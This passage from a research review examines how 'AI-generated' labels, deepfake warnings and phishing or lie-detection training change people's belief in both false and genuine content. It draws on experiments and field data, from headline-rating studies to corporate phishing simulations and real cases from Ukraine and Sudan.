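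The loss for accurate posts is credible because it resembles the losses for true headlines in direction and size. The gain for false posts is much less certain. Lin and Zhang chose their posts in a pretest with 50 people, keeping accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so all the accurate posts were convincing and all the false ones were unconvincing. If the notice merely made people less sure of their judgement, both sets of ratings would move towards the middle of the scale, producing the same crossover even if nobody regarded AI as a mark of quality. The experiment also cannot show how the notice affects ratings of convincing false posts, which do the most harm.

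With only eight posts, a peculiarity in any one of them could have affected the results. Lin and Zhang found no significant differences between the posts, but they acknowledge that their check had little power with so few. They had also predicted the opposite of both results, so their explanation came afterwards. They suggest that readers see AI as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes a careful explanation less believable. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West. In support of this explanation, the gain for false posts was smaller among participants with more negative attitudes towards AI, but only on one of the two topics. Altay and Gilardi used twice as many stories and several times as many people, and in their experiments the label lowered belief in false headlines as well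 as true ones.

### Items without a label

Labelling some items can raise belief in the unlabelled ones, which is known as the implied truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues described it in 2020, after attaching fact-check warnings to some false headlines and leaving others unmarked. According to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, the warnings lowered belief in the marked headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the unmarked ones by 0.011. In a second experiment with more prominent warnings, both effects grew, and the rise was again about a third of the fall. The rise disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" label.

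Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with genuine news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Participants judged whether the event in each image had really taken place. Labels lowered belief in labelled images by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

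Belief in unlabelled genuine photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not. The experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ. The results show no sign that labels on some images made people distrust the rest, and they suggest that genuine photographs may benefit a little.

A careful reader should also believe unlabelled posts somewhat more when other posts carry labels. Suppose 10% of posts are false, and AI made 30% of the false posts but only 10% of the true ones. If a platform labels every AI-made post, a labelled post has a 25% chance of being false and an unlabelled one about 8%. A reader who starts out 90% confident that any given post is true should drop to 75% for labelled posts and rise to 92% for the others. The rise does harm when people overestimate how many of the AI-made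 posts the platform labels. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI markers received a label. Among deepfakes that experts had identified in sensitive subject areas, 33% carried one.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment, but their second experiment does not rule out an effect as large as the German result from Pawelczyk and colleagues. Its confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.11 points, and the upper end is 2.2% of the scale's range. Altay and Gilardi also told everyone in that experiment, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would carry a label. The control group could then conclude that all its headlines came from people, which may have hidden part of the effect.

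### Images that mislead, and claims that are true anyway

The most informative experiment on images varied the origin of the image and the truth of the claim independently. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts and asked whether they believed the claim in each. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image, with six posts for each combination. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In a third group, two of the six images for each combination were mislabelled, so some human-made images carried the label and some AI images did not.

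The table shows roughly what share of people believed each kind of claim. The figures are calculated for a typical participant and post using the published statistical model, and could be off by one or two percentage points.

| Claim and image | No labels | All AI images labelled | A third mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
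| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% | 31% |

The labels lowered belief in false claims illustrated by AI images, as lawmakers hope they will. But they also lowered belief in true claims with AI images and raised belief in false claims with human-made ones. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw labels, all three changes were statistically significant, but the difference for true claims with human-made images was not. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

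People became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones (d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.41), a difference that only just reached significance. Their overall leaning towards "true" or "false" did not change, because they leaned more towards "false" on labelled posts and more towards "true" on unlabelled ones, and these shifts largely cancelled out.

The rise in belief in false claims with human-made images differs from the German result, where the gain was clearest for genuine photographs. The two experiments measured different things. A genuine photograph with a false caption shows something that really happened, so a person can correctly trust the picture more and still be misled by the post. An AI label cannot warn people about an old photograph with a new caption, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that it may even draw attention away from this older kind of deception.

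The experiment cannot show whether the labels made people too skeptical of true claims. A realistic picture seems to be evidence for the claim beside it, and the label reveals that this evidence is worthless. Someone who believed the claim because of the picture should then believe it less, even though it is true. Their belief should fall to what it would have been if they had read the words alone, but the experiment had no posts without pictures to measure that level.

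True claims with realistic AI images were also rare enough that Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough on fact-checking sites and instead made them by giving false posts new, accurate captions. In a feed where such posts are uncommon, the eight-point loss would affect few items, and the rise in belief in miscaptioned photographs could matter more. The loss will affect more items as more outlets illustrate accurate stories with AI.

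Participants were very suspicious even without labels. In the control group, they believed only about four in ten true claims and rejected about eight in ten false ones. The instruction to identify posts containing false claims probably made them more suspicious, so people scrolling through a feed might use labels differently.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Mislabelling weakened the average effect on AI images, as one would expect when a third of them carried no label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no difference in discrimination between the group with correct labels and the group with errors, and participants in both apparently kept using the labels as a guide to truth. The two groups also did not differ significantly on human-made images, but only two of the six images in each set carried a wrong label, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of trust in the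 human-made ones.

Participants could hardly tell whether the labels were accurate. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67% reported noticing unlabeled AI images, compared with 72% in the group where some AI images were in fact unlabeled. Nearly half of those who saw only correct labels thought that some human-made images were wrongly labeled. The questions may have prompted these answers. Even so, three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

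The clearest evidence on wrongly labelled genuine items comes from text. In Altay and Gilardi's noisy condition, wrongly labelled human-written headlines were rated 0.12 points lower than unlabelled ones in the same group and 0.18 points lower than those in the control group. The drops were similar for true and false headlines, though they tended to be larger for true ones. A wrong label can also change the brain's response to an image. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues in which people saw real photographs of faces, some described as AI-generated. When viewers believed that a smile was artificial, the brain's usual emotional response to it largely disappeared.

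### Suspicion in a mixed set

People can suspect that AI made an item even when it has no label. The Replicant Effect is a loss of trust in items that people think are AI-written, which occurs when they believe that human and AI work are mixed. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and described them as human-written or AI-written. The AI description lowered trust when participants thought the profiles were a mixture, but made no difference when they thought all the profiles had the same origin.

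One reason may be that a mixture gives readers something to compare. Readers can't learn anything about a particular host from a polished profile if every host uses AI, but if only some do, they may wonder why this host did not write their own. The results from Longoni and colleagues partly fit this explanation, since the penalty for an AI byline almost doubled when each person saw both kinds of byline. But their first experiment found a penalty even among people who saw only one kind. Those participants had learned beforehand that either humans or AI might have written the headlines, so they too may have had a mixture in mind.

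The effect matters for genuine content because most channels now mix human and AI writing. A host who wrote their entire profile can lose a guest's trust if the guest suspects that AI wrote some of it. Complete and accurate labels would clear that host of suspicion. Patchy labels confirm that some profiles are AI-written but leave the guest unsure about the unlabeled ones. Jakesch and colleagues did not test patchy labels, so how much they add to suspicion remains unknown.

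### Experiments in which labels changed little

Some experiments find no penalty. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same article from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating the image's source. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's newsletter.

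The image and its source line made almost no difference to how many readers asked for the newsletter. With the photograph, 36.5% asked for it when there was no credit and 39.3% when there was one. With the AI image, the figures were 37.0% without a label and 37.2% with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out average changes of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but it could have missed a loss of two or three points, the size expected from the headline experiments. The label also applied only to the picture, and the site's name gave readers another reason to trust the text.

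Few people seem to have noticed where the image came from. When asked afterwards whether it was AI-generated, 47.2% of those who had seen the uncredited photograph said yes, compared with 45.8% of those who had seen the unlabelled AI image, so their ability to tell the two apart was about zero. The figures were 42.9% for the credited photograph and 51.6% for the labelled AI image, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.2. Nearly half of those who saw the uncredited photograph therefore took a genuine news photograph for an AI image without any label or warning to prompt them, though the question itself may have suggested the idea to some and offered no "unsure" option.

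People who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whether or not they were right. Adena and colleagues conclude that AI images help an outlet when readers do not notice them and hurt it when they do, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Among people who were wrong, the comparison is between those who took an AI image for a photograph and those who took a photograph for an AI image, so it only shows again that people who believed the image was AI-generated wanted the newsletter less. Adena and colleagues did not assign that belief at random, and they measured it after the newsletter decision. Readers who disliked the article or distrusted the site may have been quicker to call its picture artificial.

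A further analysis used only the changes in belief that the randomly assigned labels had caused. It suggested that believing an image is AI-generated lowers the perceived quality of the outlet, but its estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether the belief has an effect. The analysis also assumes that the label affects readers only through their beliefs about the image, but some participants concluded from the label that AI had written the article too.

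Labels also did not change how persuasive policy arguments were. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument, for example that colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote it, some saw a label saying a human expert did, and some saw no label. The arguments moved support by almost 10 percentage points on average, regardless of the label. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share did not differ significantly either, although 92% of participants believed the label they saw.

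This result need not conflict with the headline experiments. Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument for themselves, but they have to take a headline without a source on trust, so their opinion of its author matters more. The researchers had also corrected errors in the texts, chosen less divisive issues, and described the AI as an expert trained in policy, which is more flattering than just "AI-generated". Labels may therefore do little to weaken the effect of accurate, well-argued AI text. The same finding suggests that they won't do much to blunt AI-written propaganda either.

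### Warned viewers who still believe a deepfake

Telling people outright that a video is fake does not cancel its influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video of a fictional person confessing to wrongdoing, then asked whether that person was guilty. In their second experiment, with 275 Americans, a local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, others saw a deepfake with the same script, and a control group saw a version in which background noise hid the incriminating words. Participants answered on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 for "impossible to say".

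| Video | No warning | "This video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.29 |
| Incriminating words hidden | −0.29 | – |

The warning removed most, but not all, of the deepfake's effect. Viewers who had read the warning still leaned towards guilt, while those who had not heard the confession leaned slightly the other way. This held even among people who said they believed the warning. Flagged deepfakes still influenced judgements of guilt in the other experiments too. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes the same partial effect in two more experiments, and adds that undermining the speaker's credibility did not make the warning work better.

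These figures may overstate how persistent the belief is. The official, the bribe and the video were all invented, so participants had to guess what was true within a story. Some may have reasoned that a story about a confession is probably about a guilty man. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out such explanations.

In the bribery experiment, the false warning on the real recording lowered belief in guilt by 0.89 points, or about 15% of the scale's range. In the third experiment, where a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, the drop was 0.44 points and not statistically significant. In the bribery experiment, the same warning lowered belief more for the deepfake, by 1.52 points. The warning may have helped viewers notice real flaws in the fake, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference could also be chance.

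### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Origin labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how an item was made, while harm labels, such as "false" or "manipulated", warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants did an unrelated task before rating the post's main claim, so that their ratings would not simply repeat the label.

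Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The effect of "AI-generated" differed significantly from that of "manipulated" but not from that of "false". In the second experiment, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which was less than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

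The labels' effects differed more on what people said they would do. In both experiments, the label "AI-generated" on its own had no significant effect on willingness to share, like, comment on or look further into a post. In the first experiment, "false" and "manipulated" reduced willingness to share, like and look further. A label about an image's origin may therefore persuade people that the image is artificial without making them less willing to share it.

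Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such advantage for harm labels. Their "AI-generated" and "misleading" labels lowered belief by almost exactly the same amount. But the text under the "misleading" label also stated that AI had generated the image, and added only that it "may be misleading". The study therefore compared an origin label with one that combined origin and a mild harm warning, which is a weaker test than comparing "AI-generated" with "false".

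Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so their experiments show how well labels work on such posts but not how much labels reduce trust in genuine items. The two kinds of label should differ most in that reduction. An origin label belongs on every AI-made item, so every accurate AI-made item loses some trust. A harm label belongs only on misleading items, so an accurate item loses trust only when someone has misjudged it, but it then loses more.

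The experiments with headlines allow a rough comparison. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the items that carried it by about 3.2% of the scale, and the "false" label lowered belief in false headlines by about 11.2%. If a mistaken "false" label had the same effect on a true headline, harm labels would reduce belief in accurate AI-made headlines less overall than "AI-generated" labels would, as long as fewer than about 29% of those headlines were mislabeled. The real limit could be lower, since the false deepfake warning lowered belief in the genuine confession by about 15%. Fact-checkers who examine items one by one should have an error rate well below either limit, but they only have time to check a few items.

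## Tests of training against phishing, scams and lies

Employers usually score phishing exercises only by counting clicks on fake emails, so an employee who ignores every email would pass. The largest field experiments have the same weakness. Some smaller tests have included genuine emails, and companies' records of what staff report as phishing give a rough idea of how often people doubt real messages.

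### What a simulated phishing campaign records

*Phishing in Organizations*, by Daniele Lain and two colleagues at ETH Zurich, describes a 15-month simulated phishing campaign at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Five of the emails linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. The employees knew that the company ran such exercises, but not that they were part of a study. The company logged who clicked, who then did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and who pressed the button for reporting suspicious emails.

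Employees clicked on 5.7% of the simulated emails and reported about 9%. The company did not record whether people opened the emails, so employees who did nothing with the remaining 85% may have recognised the fake, deleted it on a vague suspicion or never seen it. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed similar logs from 17 campaigns at a large university with 19,341 staff. In the campaigns that tracked opening, staff opened only 35% of the simulated emails, so most of those who were not caught out had apparently never looked at the email.

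Click counts are also a poor guide to whether training works, because usually only people who click see the training page. In the university's logs, staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. People who click once may have busier jobs or less technical knowledge, so the page did not necessarily cause the difference. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the page that follows it raise the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. This estimate can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click, because everyone who clicked was sent to the page.

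Other programmes test the same staff before and after training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a company that sent more than 13,000 simulated emails during 2024, using a first round before any training as the baseline. Such comparisons are less reliable when the emails sent before and after training differ in how convincing they are. At one American hospital system, 31% of untrained staff clicked on a fake notice about vacation policy, but fewer than 2% clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password. Sending the vacation notice before training and the password request afterwards would make the training look effective even if it had changed nothing.

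### How much the training changes clicking

The hospital figures come from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, in which Ho, Mirian and colleagues avoided these problems with a randomised control group. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who clicked saw only an error page if they were in the control group, and training if they were in one of the other four groups. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for.

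Trained employees had a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with the differences in failure rate between emails. The hospital system also required a general security course every year, and employees who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Ho and colleagues contrast this with a laboratory study in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. This difference in reading time may explain why laboratory studies tend to find larger benefits. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who saw one but didn't finish it, though this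 may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who finished a static page did no better than those who left it.

Even the 1.7-point gain may not reflect learning. The control group failed about 13.8% of the time, averaged over the ten emails. If not clicking counts as judging an email fake, lowering the threshold for suspicion by only 0.08 standard deviations would cut that to 12.1%, even if people got no better at telling fake emails from genuine ones. The same shift would raise a false-alarm rate of 11% to about 12.6%, or 16 more genuine emails doubted per 1,000. The experiment can't show whether this happened, since it recorded only responses to simulated phishing.

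The ETH Zurich experiment produced the opposite result. Half the employees were due to see a training page if they fell for a phishing email, and the other half were not. The first group clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, while the second clicked 3,087 times and took 2,155. Lain and colleagues found a possible reason in a questionnaire that 151 employees completed. Among those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. If that explanation is right, the page made people less suspicious. Reading the page was voluntary, so the result provides little evidence about compulsory training.

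Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller experiment by Lain and colleagues in which training did reduce failures slightly. But emails that only warned staff of the consequences of failing again worked just as well. Such a warning contains no clues for telling phishing from genuine email, so it probably works by making staff more cautious. *SoK* (2022), a review by Zhuo and colleagues, also reports an experiment by Canfield and colleagues in which people who expected worse consequences judged more emails to be phishing and mistook more genuine emails for phishing. Penalising staff for clicking may therefore reduce clicks on genuine email too.

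### Warnings on suspicious emails

Warnings on individual emails changed behaviour far more than training did. Lain and colleagues divided the employees into three groups of nearly equal size. The group that saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. The group that saw a short notice that the email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, and the group that also saw a list of reasons clicked 1,289 times. Both warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, and adding the list made no significant difference.

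All of these warnings were correct, because the company put them only on its own simulated phishing emails. Real mail filters add warnings to emails that look suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, so some warnings appear on genuine messages. If warnings deterred people from genuine emails as strongly as from fake ones, a wrongly flagged invoice or password notice would lose about two-thirds of its clicks. Employees may also have learned during the experiment that a warning meant an exercise, which would make the effect larger than in ordinary use. Lain and colleagues call for tests on genuine emails that look suspicious.

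### Tests that include genuine messages

Laboratory tests can measure both kinds of error, and some show that people learn from training. In 2007 Steve Sheng and colleagues asked people to judge genuine and fake websites before and after 15 minutes of training. Those who played *Anti-Phishing Phil*, a game about reading web addresses, did better than those who spent the time reading, mainly because they wrongly rejected fewer genuine sites. Ho and colleagues cite several other studies in which people sorted phishing from legitimate emails more accurately after a course. But the benefit does not last long. In some studies, scores on security quizzes had fallen back to their starting level after four or five months, and in another the improvement had disappeared after one month.

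In a test from September 2026, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues taught 30 Americans nine signs of phishing, such as urgent language and mismatched senders (*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*). The participants then judged emails, most of them written with ChatGPT, to employees of an invented energy company. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.28, so the participants told the two kinds apart fairly well but leaned towards trusting emails, even though nearly half were phishing. The test had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of this was due to the training.

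The signs that helped people catch phishing also led them to reject legitimate email. Winokur and colleagues counted how many of six features each message had, including links, urgent wording, outside senders and requests for personal information. Each additional feature made phishing easier to spot but cut the odds of recognising a legitimate email by about 32%. The problem was worst for surveys and prize offers, where people recognised 88% of the phishing emails but only 78% of the legitimate ones. Real employees might do better, because they know which prize draws their company runs and whether its payroll office sends links.

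Lessons about persuasion can also make people distrust genuine messages. In the *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* experiment, people learned to spot phishing either from a voice assistant or by other means. The groups differed significantly on 5 of 14 phishing emails but on none of the 14 legitimate ones, and participants in every group were too suspicious of the legitimate emails. One participant rejected a real email from a mayor's office because the mayor's authority seemed to be a persuasion technique. Both scammers and genuine senders, such as managers, courts and tax offices, invoke authority. The lessons on emotional language in *Bad News* may similarly lower belief in true stories, which can also use such language.

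Employers could include genuine messages in their own exercises. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024) describes a study that did this at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. The researchers studied attempts to extract sensitive information through friendly professional contact, which is hard to tell from ordinary networking. Half of 72 volunteers read slides about the problem, and the other half practised in their daily work for five weeks, with feedback. For the next year, the researchers sent both groups malicious messages mixed with harmless ones, such as an invitation to join a network for scientists, to check whether practice simply led people to report everything.

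The practised group reported more of the malicious messages, and the advantage lasted for up to 12 months, much longer than in most studies of phishing courses. This result supports training by practice and feedback. But with 36 people in each group and no more than nine harmless messages, the trial could have detected only a large rise in false alarms. Counting false alarms also misses part of the harm, because it leaves out employees who ignore a real invitation without reporting it.

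### What staff report as phishing

Staff reports of suspected phishing provide evidence from ordinary work. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees of a large bank reported between January 2022 and April 2023. The table compares these emails with those reported in the ETH Zurich experiment, excluding simulated phishing from both. The percentages are calculated from the published figures.

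| | *Phishing in Organizations* | Doing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 21,000 | About 60,000 |
| Period | 15 months | 15 months |
| Reported emails, without simulations | 7,191 | About 38,300 |
| Harmless | 49% | 45% |
| Malicious | 18% | 34% |
| Spam, or dubious but not directly dangerous | 33% | 17% |
| Could not be classified | – | 3% |
| Harmless emails reported per 100 employees | 17 | 29 |

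In both organisations, harmless emails made up nearly half of what staff reported. Lain and colleagues give the average accuracy of reports as 68%, but this figure seems to include correct reports of simulated emails, which the company sent itself and which accounted for about 60% of all reports. Among reports of real emails, fewer than one in five concerned a malicious message. For the company, this share is what remains after subtracting harmless emails and spam.

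Despite these proportions, employees rarely reported harmless emails. Over 15 months, they reported about one for every six people at the company and fewer than one for every three at the bank. Each person must have received hundreds or thousands of genuine emails in that time, so employees reported a far smaller share than the 11% that participants flagged in the laboratory. Zheng and Becker (2023) note in *Checking, nudging or scoring?* that people become more suspicious when security is their main task, as it is in most experiments but not at work. Reporting an email also takes more conviction than deleting it or leaving it unanswered. The rate of unwarranted doubt at work is therefore above the reporting rate and probably well below the laboratory rate.

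The bank's records contain some signs that training made staff more suspicious. The number of different harmless emails that staff reported peaked while they were taking a compulsory online course. Reports of harmless emails also seemed to rise during and after a wave of simulated phishing in November 2022, while reports of malicious emails did not. A lower threshold for finding an email suspicious would produce this pattern. But the bank had no control group, and Doing and colleagues found no change in overall reporting that they could attribute to the simulation. They describe the evidence that training increases reports of harmless emails as limited.

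A peak in December came from a genuine email that asked the bank's employees to change their expired passwords within 60 minutes, which many of them reported. Training could not have helped them much, since the email had the time pressure and the request about passwords that security courses warn against. Across the records, 80% of the harmless emails that staff reported contained time pressure, compared with 72% of the malicious ones. Staff had probably reported these harmless emails because they looked suspicious, so the comparison does not show that urgency is a useless clue in general. Employers could still prevent some false alarms by changing how they write their emails.

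### Training people to detect lies

Researchers have also tested lie-detection courses using both truthful statements and lies. In 2002 Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin applied signal detection theory to earlier experiments. They found that training and experience made people more inclined to judge a speaker deceptive, but no better at distinguishing lies from truths. Police investigators showed the same tendency to judge speakers deceptive.

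A larger meta-analysis by Valerie Hauch and colleagues in 2016 was more favourable. It pooled 30 studies with control groups and found that training improved overall accuracy (effect size 0.33). People became better at recognising lies (0.42), while their accuracy on truthful statements hardly changed (0.06). The average trainee therefore seems to have become better at telling lies from truths, as in the training with labelled headlines, though some individual courses may only have raised suspicion.

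Training about what people say worked better than training about gestures or tone of voice. Courses that taught signs of truthfulness improved accuracy only on truthful statements. Phishing courses rarely teach signs that an email is genuine. The nine signs that Winokur and colleagues taught, for example, were all signs of phishing. Also teaching staff how their own payroll office or bank normally writes might reduce false alarms.

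### When checking makes suspicion cheap

Security staff can defend training that causes many false alarms by arguing that missing a fraud does far more harm than checking a doubt. This argument holds only if people do check, and if checks are quick and rare enough to remain a small burden.

People often decide without checking. In the experiment in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, participants knew that they had to tell phishing from genuine email and could ask for more information about a message. They judged about three-quarters of both kinds correctly, but asked for more information about only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. They had nothing at stake, so they may check more at work. Still, the defence depends on people treating doubt as a reason to find out more, which these participants rarely did.

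A reporting button can help employees check emails they doubt, if someone answers their reports. In the ETH Zurich experiment, all employees who reported a legitimate email received the result. Software made most of the decisions, and IT staff handled only about 1.5 reported emails a day from more than 21,000 people, so a false alarm creates little work for a company with a system like this. Early reports also protect other staff, and about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes. During the last five months of the experiment, staff reports would have exposed 252 large phishing campaigns.

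At the bank, reporting an email also moved it to the deleted folder. If the email was genuine, the employee had to retrieve it, which delayed whatever it asked for. Doing and colleagues therefore recommend quickly confirming whether reported emails are genuine, and advise employers to count the disruption to genuine email as a drawback of cautious reporting. They also suggest telling employees that they were right to report a harmless but suspicious-looking email, because simply correcting them might discourage them from reporting again.

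Zheng and Becker tried to make checking easier still. Without mentioning phishing, they asked 27 university staff to play the role of a professor and work through simulated inboxes. One inbox had a "check" button next to the sender's details. In its final version, the button listed earlier emails from the same address or, if there were none, asked whether the user was expecting a message. Participants who used it found it helped them trust legitimate emails as well as question suspicious ones. Many did not notice the button until a researcher pointed it out, and the study did not measure whether it made judgements more accurate. A list of past emails would also give false reassurance if a criminal had taken over the sender's account.

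As a rough calculation, suppose an employee receives 10,000 genuine emails and 20 phishing emails a year, and training makes them more suspicious by the amount that could explain the result at UC San Diego Health. They would click on about 0.34 fewer phishing emails a year and doubt about 160 more genuine ones. If every doubt led to a two-minute check, they would spend more than five extra hours a year checking, or about 16 hours for each click avoided. A company would gladly accept that to prevent a serious breach, but many clicks do no damage. The reporting figures suggest that real employees doubt far fewer emails than this, so they would spend less time checking for each click avoided. If they delete the doubtful emails instead of checking them, the harm could be much greater than the lost time.

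Phishing exercises have other drawbacks that a comparison of one fraud with one phone call leaves out. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the exercises increased stress or left people tired of warnings, although employees in other studies welcomed them. The company in the ETH Zurich experiment had to cancel one simulated scam email, written in the chief executive's name, because it confused staff.

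Bank customers can lose more relative to their means, so the case for suspicion is stronger. But checking is harder for them because they have no IT department to examine a message and may have to wait on the phone. When a customer cancels a payment after seeing a warning on the payment screen, the bank's records don't show whether the customer escaped a scammer or abandoned a genuine purchase. A bank that counts every cancelled payment as a prevented fraud makes the same mistake as an employer who counts only clicks. To measure the warning's benefit, the bank would have to show it to a random share of customers and then find out which of the abandoned payments were genuine.

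The defence is weakest for judgements about people. An investigator who wrongly takes a truthful suspect for a liar often cannot check by ringing an official number, and further questioning may only deepen the suspicion. The suspect suffers most of the harm from this mistake, so an investigator who weighs only the harm of missing a lie will judge people to be lying on too little evidence.

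## Distrust of genuine content outside experiments

In everyday life, doubt about genuine content is usually recorded only when people express it publicly, for example in tweets or book reviews, or answer a survey about it. These records show that people reject real footage, photographs and writing even when no researcher has warned them. But the records cover only people who spoke up or were surveyed, and they seldom show what made them suspicious.

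### Real footage from Ukraine and Sudan

In 2022 a fault in a video made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Many Twitter users took the video for a deepfake, and some concluded that the Russian president was seriously ill or in hiding. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,231 tweets from that year that mentioned deepfakes together with Putin, Ukraine or its president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In 60 tweets people called real media fake, while only 11 correctly identified a deepfake. In 85, people distrusted footage from the war in Ukraine because of deepfakes, and 21 described the whole war as a deepfake.

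Even fairly accurate viewers could produce a ratio like 60 to 11, because there were very few deepfakes to catch. Suppose that 1% of war videos are deepfakes, and that viewers catch three-quarters of those and wrongly reject 4% of the genuine videos. For every 1,000 videos, they would make about 8 correct accusations and 40 false ones, which is close to the ratio in the tweets. The search terms also left out viewers who believed genuine footage and had no reason to write the word "deepfake". The study therefore shows that false accusations happened, but not how common they were among viewers.

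Warnings may have done some good in the same war. Before the invasion, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. In March 2022 hackers put such a video on a Ukrainian news site, and 36 of the tweets described it as something people had been told to expect. The fake was poor and Zelensky debunked it himself, so it might have failed without the warning. Twomey and colleagues conclude that raising awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in legitimate videos. Their data fit that conclusion but don't test it, because the study did not compare people who had heard the government's warning with people who had not.

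After civil war broke out in Sudan in April 2023, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, who commands the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. They dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated, or said it showed a twin or a robot. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports. Among the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after the rumour, 52.6% believed the video was real, and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

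That is a large share, but it does not show that nearly half of these people distrust video in general. Politicians had told them that this man was dead, and many wanted it to be true. A third of the survey's 557 respondents said the news of his death had made them happy. The figure also combines people who rejected the video with people who could not decide. Mohamed notes that AI-generated disinformation was still limited in Sudan, so few of the doubters can have become suspicious because deepfakes had fooled them. But they had seen plenty of false text and old footage with new captions.

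Two American cases from 2026 show other ways people come to distrust genuine content. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) reports that after a real assault on congresswoman Ilhan Omar, former congressional candidate Ted Howze posted a fake photo of her on Facebook and told readers that the attack was staged. Most commenters believed the photo was real, a few pointed out that it looked AI-generated, and others could not tell. The people who were fooled doubted a real event because they trusted a fake image.

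The other case is a photo of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company. Poynter, an American journalism institute, uses it as an example of real evidence that was hard to believe because earlier posts had been manipulated with AI. It is reasonable for someone who has seen a source post altered pictures to expect more of them and to want confirmation of the next one. This doubt would become general distrust only if the person then doubted a news agency's photograph for the same reason.

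### Photographs and books that people take for AI-made

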